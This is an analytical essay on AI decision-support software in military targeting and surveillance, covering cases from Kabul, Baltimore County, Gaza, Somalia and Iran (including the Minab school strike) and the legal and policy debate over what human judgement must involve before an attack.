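On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children. An attack three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence reports indicated that more might follow. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. His main conclusions are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021).

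The strike team had watched the car and its driver for about eight hours and sincerely but wrongly believed that both posed an imminent threat. Said found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for an existing belief.

Said did not doubt the intelligence itself. According to Janes, he thought the error probably lay in linking it to a particular house and car. If so, a reviewer who rechecked the intelligence reports would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to check whether the car was the one the reports described, a step that Sari calls individuation.

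Ordinary details seemed to confirm the link. The Intercept (2021) reports that the signs included picking up a laptop bag and driving a Toyota Corolla, a common car on Afghan roads. Signs this common are about as likely to appear whether or not the link is real (a likelihood ratio close to 1). A team that watches for eight hours will see more of them, and if it counts each one as support, it will grow more confident without learning much.

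The footage also contained evidence against the strike. Careful study of the video showed signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported from Said's briefing, but he stressed that this study was done without the pressure of the moment. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues (2022) described the released footage in The New York Times as fuzzy and hard to interpret in real time. The support teams operating the surveillance could add context only through a secure chat. Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike.

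These two cases show that people watching video can mistakenly see a rifle or bomb without any help from software. They don't give an error rate, because both became known as disasters and nobody has counted the times other crews correctly held their fire. A fair test of a decision-support system would compare it with trained people reviewing the same footage without it.

### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

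At Kenwood High School in Maryland, the reviewers were right and armed police came anyway. On the evening of 20 October 2025, software from the company Omnilert, which searches the school system's camera footage for guns, flagged a student, Taki Allen, outside the building. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official sequence:

| Time | Event |
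|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only a snack packet. Body camera footage shows the officers second-guessing the alert, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

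An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the software's error on the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. But Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the packet had not caused the alert, The Baltimore Banner reported. On this account, the software reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. The detector that mistook a shooting stance for a handgun had made a similar error.

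The inspector general's report also explains how the cancellation went unnoticed. The principal opened the alert from a text message on a phone, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image, which can cause a phone user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police. Fifteen people had received the alert, most of them for information only. School officials said principals had received training, but the inspector general could not verify this because there were no attendance records.

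A reviewer's rejection of a flag protects someone only if it stops everyone who might act on it. If reviewers reject 60% of wrong flags but one rejection in ten never reaches the people with guns, review stops only 54% of wrong flags. Extra recipients add to the risk. If each of 15 people had an independent 1% chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, about 14% of cancelled alerts would still bring officers to the school. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use the company's app so that they all see alerts in the same format.

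Human review made this system much better than the software alone. Since 2023 the system had sent thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Without reviewers, officers might have responded to all of them. But with so few alerts needing police, somebody who cancelled every one without looking would nearly always be right. We therefore cannot tell from the school system's record of correct cancellations whether its reviewers would recognise a real gun.

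### Making review effective

A long list of flags leaves reviewers little time for each one. At 20 minutes each, the 2,465 flags in the base-rate example would take one analyst about 103 eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, a review time reported from Gaza, they would take less than 14 hours. But the Kabul team had eight hours and was still wrong. Extra time helps most when reviewers use it to look for evidence that could prove the flag wrong.

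A reviewer can look for such evidence by asking what innocent people would do in the same situation. Families on a long journey through Uruzgan would also set out before dawn, stop to pray and help one another's cars across a river. None of this distinguished them from fighters, but the presence of small children did. A force could assign one analyst to argue that the people on the screen are civilians, starting from the original footage without seeing the software's label or hearing the crew's theory.

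The analyst also needs the authority to stop the attack. In Uruzgan the screeners who saw the children had to rely on the drone pilot to tell the ground commander, and the pilot disagreed with them. If the screeners had been able to speak to the commander directly, he could have heard "at least one child" instead of "possible children". A stronger safeguard would be to suspend the strike after any report of a child until someone resolves the disagreement. Fighters would sometimes escape, particularly if they learned to travel with children, so a commander would need to be able to lift the suspension if new evidence justified it.

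Training should cover the recognition task as well as the software. The cadets' results suggest that knowing what an enemy aircraft looks like is at least as useful as knowing about AI. At a checkpoint, the equivalent is knowing what local farmers carry, how clinic guards dress and what a rifle looks like in a bad picture.

Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Participants in the aircraft experiments learned after every practice round whether they had been right. An analyst who approves a strike may never find out, and even an official inquiry can mislead at first. The Department of Defense acknowledged that its initial reviews of the Kabul strike had failed to assess all the facts accurately. Green Left's *Pentagon doc reveals US lied about Afghan civilians killed* (2023), drawing on a New York Times analysis of a military report, makes the harsher claim that officials knew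 the strike had probably killed civilians and lied about it.

A force can provide some of this feedback by planting flags it knows to be wrong among the real ones, and removing them before anyone can act on them. This measures the detection rate directly and keeps errors common enough that reviewers continue to expect them. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones, including the pipes that look like rifles, or the test will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. A precise estimate also requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, while 120 out of 200 would narrow the range to about 53% to 67%.

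## What is known from Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Armed forces rarely publish which strikes relied on software, or how often their reviewers catch targets that it has wrongly flagged. Most public knowledge of AI decision-support systems in combat comes from anonymous officers, a few official statements and organisations that count civilian deaths. A reliable death count can show how much harm a campaign did, but not what the software contributed to it.

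### Lavender and Where's Daddy?

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account by six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, a machine-learning program. They said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned from data about known members and searched the population for people with similar features. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a suspected militant.

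The threshold changed during the war. One officer said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to list police and civil-defence workers, most of whom are legally civilians. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names. Shoker and Dorsey recount in *Testing the Limits* that some soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to check each name. The officers said they used this time mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

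The officers also said the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names before approving the list for use, and had found about 90% of them correct. If 10% were wrong, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 wrong names. Checking only each person's sex would remove few of them. If one in ten of the wrong names belonged to a woman, the check would catch 370 and leave 3,330, lowering the share of wrong names from 10% to 9.1%.

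The true share could be higher than 10%, because any loosening of the threshold after the army took the sample would have added more doubtful names. People in the sample were also reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. Under the ICRC's test, affiliation alone does not make anyone a lawful target.

According to the officers, Where's Daddy? tracked listed men and sent an alert when one entered his family's home, where the army then bombed him. They said strikes sometimes came hours after the alert, when the man had left but his family was still there. This error could occur even if the listing and the alert were correct, because nobody had confirmed that he was still inside. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

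In a statement that The Guardian published the same month, the Israeli military rejected the main points. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources to give analysts current information on members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the person meets the legal definition and the army's own further restrictions. Commanders must then weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage for each strike, without using fixed categories. The military denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

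| Point in dispute | The officers | The military | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that predicts membership | A database that analysts consult | Its code, training data and output |
| What a listing meant | Officers treated it much like a human decision | It approved nobody for attack | The files on individual strikes |
| Length and depth of review | About 20 seconds, mainly to check sex | An independent examination of each target | Logs of how long analysts took and which intelligence they opened |
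| Civilians nearby | Fixed limits by rank | A separate assessment for each strike | The orders in force in late 2023 |
| Strikes on homes | Alerts led to attacks on family houses | No policy of mass killing in homes | The times of alerts, later checks and strikes |

Both accounts could be partly true, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what people did. The accounts are harder to reconcile on what Lavender is. The Guardian also reported in April 2024 that the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, the military intelligence unit, had spoken publicly a year earlier about using machine learning to find unknown members of a group from the known ones. Those remarks make it difficult to accept the military's denial, as worded, that any system tries to predict membership. They do not confirm the 20 seconds or the error rate, which still depend on anonymous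 testimony.

Later publications have made that testimony look better corroborated than it is. Dorsey and Bo base their legal case study on the reported use of Lavender, Where's Daddy? and The Gospel, a system that marks buildings. In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, Gault (2026) writes that the Israeli military told journalists it had not vetted Lavender's lists thoroughly. But he links to the +972 investigation, in which anonymous officers said this and the military denied it.

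Nobody outside the army can tell how many deaths in Gaza resulted from Lavender listing someone as a target. Shoker and Dorsey note that the war damaged or destroyed more than 80% of Gaza's buildings, but that figure covers every kind of attack.

### Early Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by training software to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took its place. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, examines what happened to civilians in Somalia after the software arrived there in December 2017. The date comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

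Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives Airwars' counts for the two years on either side of that date. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
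| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Much of the rise in deaths is due to the larger number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

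That higher toll is weak evidence of a change. If one strike in seven harmed civilians in the first period and one in five in the second, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A single strike can also change the average considerably. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department has accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians. One such strike in Somalia would have nearly doubled the toll of the second period.

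The strikes may also have changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted the near-certainty requirement for strikes there. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each. Maven, which was partly meant to find more targets, might also have increased the number of strikes, but the Pentagon has not said which strikes used it.

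The investigation names these other factors and does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. It found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, the benefits its advocates claim. But the data could not have revealed a modest improvement, because the totals could look the same if Maven had made each strike somewhat safer while the new rules made each one more dangerous. A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, which would require classified records.

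Early Maven models performed poorly in unfamiliar places. Manson reports detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) reports that in early tests on tanks, the system was right 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, and that snow cut the system's accuracy to 30%. None of these figures is known to apply to Somalia, where the terrain was familiar because the models were first trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

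Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is known. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

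If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Without that detection, nobody would have had to decide during the raid who was inside it. A detector that finds more objects than people do also gives people more decisions to make, and its accuracy at finding vehicles does not affect how well they make those decisions.

### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By then the Pentagon was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining drone, satellite, radar and text data on one screen and managing targets. American forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Just Security describes as ten times what they could process before Maven. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

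The figure of "about 1,000 targets a day" fits only the opening of the campaign, though it is often used to describe the whole. Shoker and Dorsey give a total of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The pace alone does not prove that checks were superficial. At 20 minutes per target, 42 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one shift, which a large headquarters could manage, and staff may have prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance. Showing whether the checks were superficial would require evidence of who checked what, and against which sources.

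Language models had some part in this work, but their exact role is disputed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn court filing that a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. This is the firmest evidence that a language model helped with targeting, but "contributed" could mean anything from ranking targets to summarising documents.

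The evidence about Anthropic's model Claude comes from the press. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But the New York Times, in an article reprinted as Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, wrote that Claude does not directly create targets and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference may be partly in the wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer approves it. It still matters for verification, because an officer who receives a "suggested target" may look less hard for reasons to reject it.

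Shoker and Dorsey report that Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the war. This count doesn't separate strikes that involved AI from those that did not. Dividing it by the number of American targets would also be misleading, because Israel was bombing Iran as well.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. The local prosecutor reported 156, including 120 pupils, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

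Trump at first blamed Iran. Within two weeks, The New York Times reported a preliminary American finding that CENTCOM had fired at coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database still listed the school as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, although a wall had separated the two for a decade. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which is hostile to the administration, recounts the finding.

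The information needed to correct the entry already existed. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays American reporting that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The entry was therefore at least seven years out of date when the missiles were launched.

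Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, people involved in the Pentagon's review were blaming overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence and old images. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), summarising what they told Bloomberg, reports that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, never assessed the site. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg's sources did not suggest otherwise.

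The most important disagreement is about warnings. In CCTV's account, some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If that account is right, staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the entry was sound, although nobody had made the software responsible for checking. That would be an error of omission, of a kind the aircraft experiments left out.

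The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that three sources gave CNN a different version. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency". If so, the software worked and human checking failed. Both versions could be true if the alerts appeared in one program and the staff who approved the strike relied on another. The system's logs would show which warnings reached whom, and the published inquiry could settle the question.

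As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published the report. Investigators gave CENTCOM their findings in April, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the organisation. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections.

The UN mission's findings are therefore the only official ones available in full. In September the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime, and described the school as clearly identifiable. It also found that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", which matters because a mistake, even a careless one, is generally not enough for a war crime. The US State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

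According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had gone astray. This can be reconciled with the American preliminary finding, because the missiles apparently hit the building CENTCOM aimed at, but CENTCOM was mistaken about what the building was.

The evidence so far suggests that the error began with the outdated entry and that human checking failed to catch it. None of these accounts describes a program labelling an image of a school as a base. Maven reportedly moved the entry onto a list of recommended targets in minutes, work that had taken hours in earlier wars, and may have made staff feel that somebody had already checked it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.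 The law supports that view because the attack was planned, a school has the benefit of the doubt under Article 52, and anyone who looked at a recent satellite image could have seen the football pitch.

### Evidence that the software protects civilians

The same failure is also the best argument for using more software. A program that compared each target's entry with recent images, and blocked any entry that no one had confirmed for several years, might have saved the school. People could have made the same comparison, but there were thousands of entries and they evidently did not. People have also misidentified targets without software, as in the strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul.

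A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, together with an AI assistant. The Pentagon reported that these tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise.

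Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy. A 97% cut would reduce a 20-minute check to 36 seconds. An analyst could use the time saved to check every target on a list instead of a sample, which would protect civilians, or to approve 800 targets in a shift instead of 24. The exercise does not show which would happen in a war, or how many schools and clinics the faster check would miss.

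Shoker and Dorsey make a comparison, for a different purpose, that a defender could also use against the claim that AI has made war deadlier for civilians than ever. They cite a reported average of 300 civilian deaths a day in the "shock and awe" campaign against Iraq in 2003. Airwars' count for Iran works out at about 42 a day. The comparison supports little else, because the American-led forces of 2003 also invaded Iraq on the ground, the two figures cover periods of different lengths, and precision weapons have improved for reasons unrelated to target selection. No public data from Gaza, Somalia or Iran show that a decision-support system reduced civilian deaths.

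### Targeting practice as the cause

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in Lawfare in April 2026 that targeting practice explains such failures better than AI does. Much of the evidence supports this view. In Somalia, the rules for strikes had changed before the software arrived. In Minab, a person could have corrected the database in 2019. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, commanders lowered the threshold, accepted a 20-second check and allowed 15 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and a better classifier would not have changed those decisions.

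Former American officials told O'Connor much the same about Iran. They said the systems had largely worked as their programmers intended, and that the people using them might be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

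But the practice depended on the software. Although commanders chose the pace in Iran, they could not have chosen one ten times as fast without Maven. Suppose one database entry in 200 is badly out of date and nobody rechecks the entries. A force that processes 100 targets a day would attack a wrong one every two days on average. At 1,000 a day, it would attack five wrong ones daily, even with equally good data and equal care over each target. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Gault that faster target creation and faster strikes raise doubts about how much human control remains, since people trust systems most when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry.

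## Who must decide: rules and positions on human judgement

Governments, armed forces and their critics mostly agree that a human must be responsible for every attack, but they disagree about what that person must do before approving one and whether software may do part of it. A decision-support system by definition leaves the final decision to a person, so a rule that only requires a human in the process would change nothing. Lawyers and campaigners hold at least five positions on what else the law requires, or should require.

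### People must make the legal assessment

In its 2026 paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC argues that nobody may delegate the legal assessment of an attack to a machine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can apply IHL only through what people decide and do.
2. Whether a person or object is a lawful target depends on circumstances that can change quickly, and somebody has to judge them in context.
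3. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack remain accountable for that judgement.
4. They must therefore make it themselves, although machines may carry out technical tasks.

People must also judge whether the machine's work is good enough for the attack to be lawful. The paper does not cover decision support, but the ICRC used the same reasoning in a submission to the UN on military AI and accepted that commanders may use decision-support tools. At the checkpoint, software could report a rifle, but a soldier would have to decide whether the man carrying it is a lawful target.

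The step from accountability to personal judgement is open to challenge, because commanders answer for many things they have not assessed themselves. A commander who orders fire on a squad by a bridge may be relying on a sergeant's conclusion that the men are enemy soldiers. One could argue that he should also be able to rely on a program that makes fewer mistakes. The ICRC's first premise suggests a reply. The sergeant, unlike a program, has legal duties too, so a person bound by the law has still made the judgement, and the commander can ask him what he saw.

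That reply is convincing, but it doesn't show where a technical task ends and a legal assessment begins. A classifier can output a description, such as "camouflage jacket", or a legal conclusion, such as "combatant". If it outputs "combatant", whoever defined that class has already made part of the legal assessment, perhaps years before the attack. A force that accepts the ICRC's view should at least have its software output descriptions rather than legal conclusions.

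### People and machines can share verification

Sari starts from how armed forces select targets, with people and machines both helping to narrow many candidates down to a few. Verification has several elements and concerns the actual person or object under attack. An operator who sends an autonomous weapon to look for a type of vehicle doesn't yet know which vehicle it will strike. On Sari's account, the operator therefore cannot complete the verification when activating the weapon. Some of it remains to be done afterwards, and the question is how to divide it between operator and machine.

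The ICRC holds instead that the attack begins when the user activates the weapon, and that by then the user must have assessed every strike it might make. The difference also affects proportionality, because an operator who has not yet verified a target cannot have properly weighed the expected civilian harm against the advantage of striking it.

Sharing the work between people and software is less controversial in decision support, because a person acts last. Software might follow the man in the clip from one camera to the next, while an officer judges how reliable the evidence is and applies the law. The danger is that the people responsible for each part assume a check was made in the other, as may have happened with the outdated entry for the school in Minab.

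A defender of Sari's approach can reply that human staffs divide their work too, and that the remedy is to assign each check explicitly. This works for most checks, but a force can't let a classifier assess its own reliability, because the classifier's confidence score is part of what somebody has to assess.

### Approval can be an empty form

Other writers accept that a person must approve each attack but argue that approval does not prove anyone has judged it. In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, Villar distinguishes control from judgement. An operator has control if the weapon cannot fire without his command, but he exercises judgement only if he works out whether the attack would be lawful, which requires knowing the circumstances.

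Villar argues that software which generates targets deprives the operator of knowledge about the person targeted. It selects features that correlate with past targets but may have no legal significance, then gives the operator a finished recommendation to accept or reject, which may not show what the person was doing. Villar does not call for a ban and has no objection to tools that only display information, since the operator still draws the conclusion. Villar worries that human approval makes decision support look more legitimate than autonomous weapons, because the public takes it as a sign of care.

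Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists training, information, time and procedures as what a decision-maker needs to exercise judgement. Software can undermine all of them. Neural networks are hard to explain, secrecy can hide how a system works, and its developers may not have recorded what data went into it. Officers then apply the law to a picture of events that they cannot check, and the screen may show no sign that it is wrong.

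*The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* argues that the duties of constant care and precaution apply before and during any proportionality assessment. An officer who only approves a computed estimate of civilian deaths may therefore have skipped those duties. The legal researcher Geairon makes the milder claim that decision support leaves the rules unchanged but shapes what commanders can foresee, compare and justify.

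Villar's argument is weakest where it treats a recommendation as preventing judgement. An officer can often open the original footage, and by a rough estimate the West Point cadets caught 69% of wrong advice. If a unit gives its reviewers only 20 seconds, the problem lies in the unit's rules. Against this, Human Rights Watch makes the good point that armed forces value this software for its speed, and that speed takes away the time judgement needs. It also argues that a force may not choose a method that creates time pressure and then use that pressure to excuse failing to take precautions.

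The evidence supports the claim that approval does not guarantee judgement, but it does not show that software that recommends targets makes judgement impossible. Villar's distinction between displaying and recommending is hard to maintain, because a screen that sorts people by threat score already recommends whom to look at first.

### Existing law is enough

ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States and Russia are among the states that oppose a new treaty and argue that existing law suffices. Michael Schmitt, an American law-of-war scholar and former military lawyer, has defended a similar view of autonomous weapons since at least 2013, as have other lawyers with US military backgrounds.

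Applied to decision support, the case against a new treaty starts from a point the ICRC accepts, that IHL covers any technology. An officer who approves a target without making a feasible check already breaks Article 57, so no new rule is needed to outlaw rubber-stamping. On this view, an attack should be judged by whether it complies with the law, and software may make compliance more likely. A treaty that prescribed one form of human control could therefore force an army to use a method that harms more civilians.

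The ICRC accepts that careful use of decision support can improve compliance in some circumstances. A program might collect online information about where civilians are, or recommend weapons and methods of attack that reduce incidental harm. But the ICRC warns that software cannot repair a targeting policy that breaks the law, and would probably spread the resulting harm faster and further.

Critics object that existing law leaves open the points in dispute. States disagree about how much doubt an attacker may accept, and nobody has settled how much checking is feasible when a program proposes hundreds of targets a day. Without published error rates, outsiders also can't tell whether software has improved compliance anywhere.

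Defenders of the existing law can answer that a treaty phrase such as "meaningful human control" would be just as vague, and that a force willing to ignore Article 57 would ignore a new article too. This is a fair objection to vague new rules, but it is less persuasive against specific ones, such as a list of sources that an officer must open before approving a person as a target. Such a list would settle in advance which sources the officer has to check, which lawyers can now only argue about after the attack.

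### No AI recommendations until new rules exist

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, wants states to stop using AI to recommend targets until they have agreed on rules. Guyot and Moyes (2026) make its case in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*. They argue that the law of war depends on moments when a morally engaged person decides, and that AI targeting threatens to remove the substance of those decisions. They say it also encourages mass surveillance and the labelling of people for the purpose of violence, and that biased data can lead to attacks on the wrong people. So far, they argue, states have used it to attack more targets with little human evaluation.

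They want future rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis of life-and-death decisions, to let people keep their personal data out of these systems, and to make states disclose how they use the systems. Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots propose a moratorium on AI "as the basis for targeting decisions". One of their conditions for lifting it is that a system's speed and scale stay within what its users can mentally handle.

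A halt would have drawbacks, because some software might catch errors that people miss, such as an outdated database entry for a school. Guyot and Moyes answer that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have suffered. They could also answer that their proposal concerns systems that generate, identify or recommend targets, so a program that only looked for reasons to cancel an attack would seem to remain permissible. But a weapon detector on a sentry's screen also helps to identify targets, so states would have to decide whether the halt covers it.

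Compliance is a harder problem. The ICRC points out that states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them widely. Inspectors can examine a laser, but they may be unable to tell whether a program or human analysts compiled a target list. A state that suspected its enemy of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat as well. This is a reason to doubt that all states would observe a halt, though a single state could still adopt one for its own forces.

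### American, British and NATO policy

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, require a person to approve every target or define "appropriate". American officials have said in UN talks that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation.

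The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It therefore covers a missile that an officer fires at a man on a target list. It does not clearly cover a separate headquarters program that put him on the list, and it sets no minimum standard for how the officer checks his entry. Tan argued in July 2026 that the Pentagon's definitions need updating but not an overhaul. Sari, whose sources run to August 2026, still quotes the 2023 version of the directive.

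Other American policy favours rapid adoption of AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes this a priority and orders officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Both chambers must pass such provisions before they can become law.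 An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has retained authority, so a requirement to retain it would do little to limit the use of decision-support systems unless it specified what humans must check.

British policy, published in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. Britain is developing ASGARD, a digital targeting system intended to cut the time between finding and attacking a target from hours or days to minutes. The army took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, about four months after signing the contract. Human Rights Watch cites reports that a person remains in the loop for now, but that officials have not ruled out more autonomy.

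In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. One requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Others include reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. Like the British policy, the principles apply to many kinds of system because they set no measurable standard. Human Rights Watch argues that international declarations on "responsible" military AI are similarly abstract and may obscure what the law already requires.

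### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Villar recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to let its language models be used for fully autonomous weapons, and its dispute with the Pentagon escalated. The company said it refused because current models are not reliable enough, not because such weapons are always wrong. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. It believed that the law and its own policy, rather than a supplier, should determine where a human is necessary.

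The two positions differed because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so "any lawful use" can include a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself.

The disagreement did not concern decision support, and American forces reportedly went on to use Anthropic's model Claude with Maven in Iran. Villar objects that the company's red line makes a person's authorisation look like the central safeguard. An officer could approve every suggestion without reading it and still not cross that line. In the company's defence, it is much easier to write a contract term about whether a person approved an attack than about how well they considered it.

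### What the UN talks leave out

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has done the detailed work. Its draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, describes these systems as weapons combined with technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human" who operates the system. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), from the previous December, used very similar words.

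Decision-support software falls outside this description because it applies no force and a person intervenes before the attack. The quality of that intervention does not matter. If the Israeli officers' account is accurate, Lavender did much of the identifying and selecting of people, but a 20-second human review would still keep it outside the description.

At the group's last session, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system is capable of, not on its purpose or main function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The description would therefore seem to cover an air-defence battery with an automatic mode, even while an operator approves every shot.

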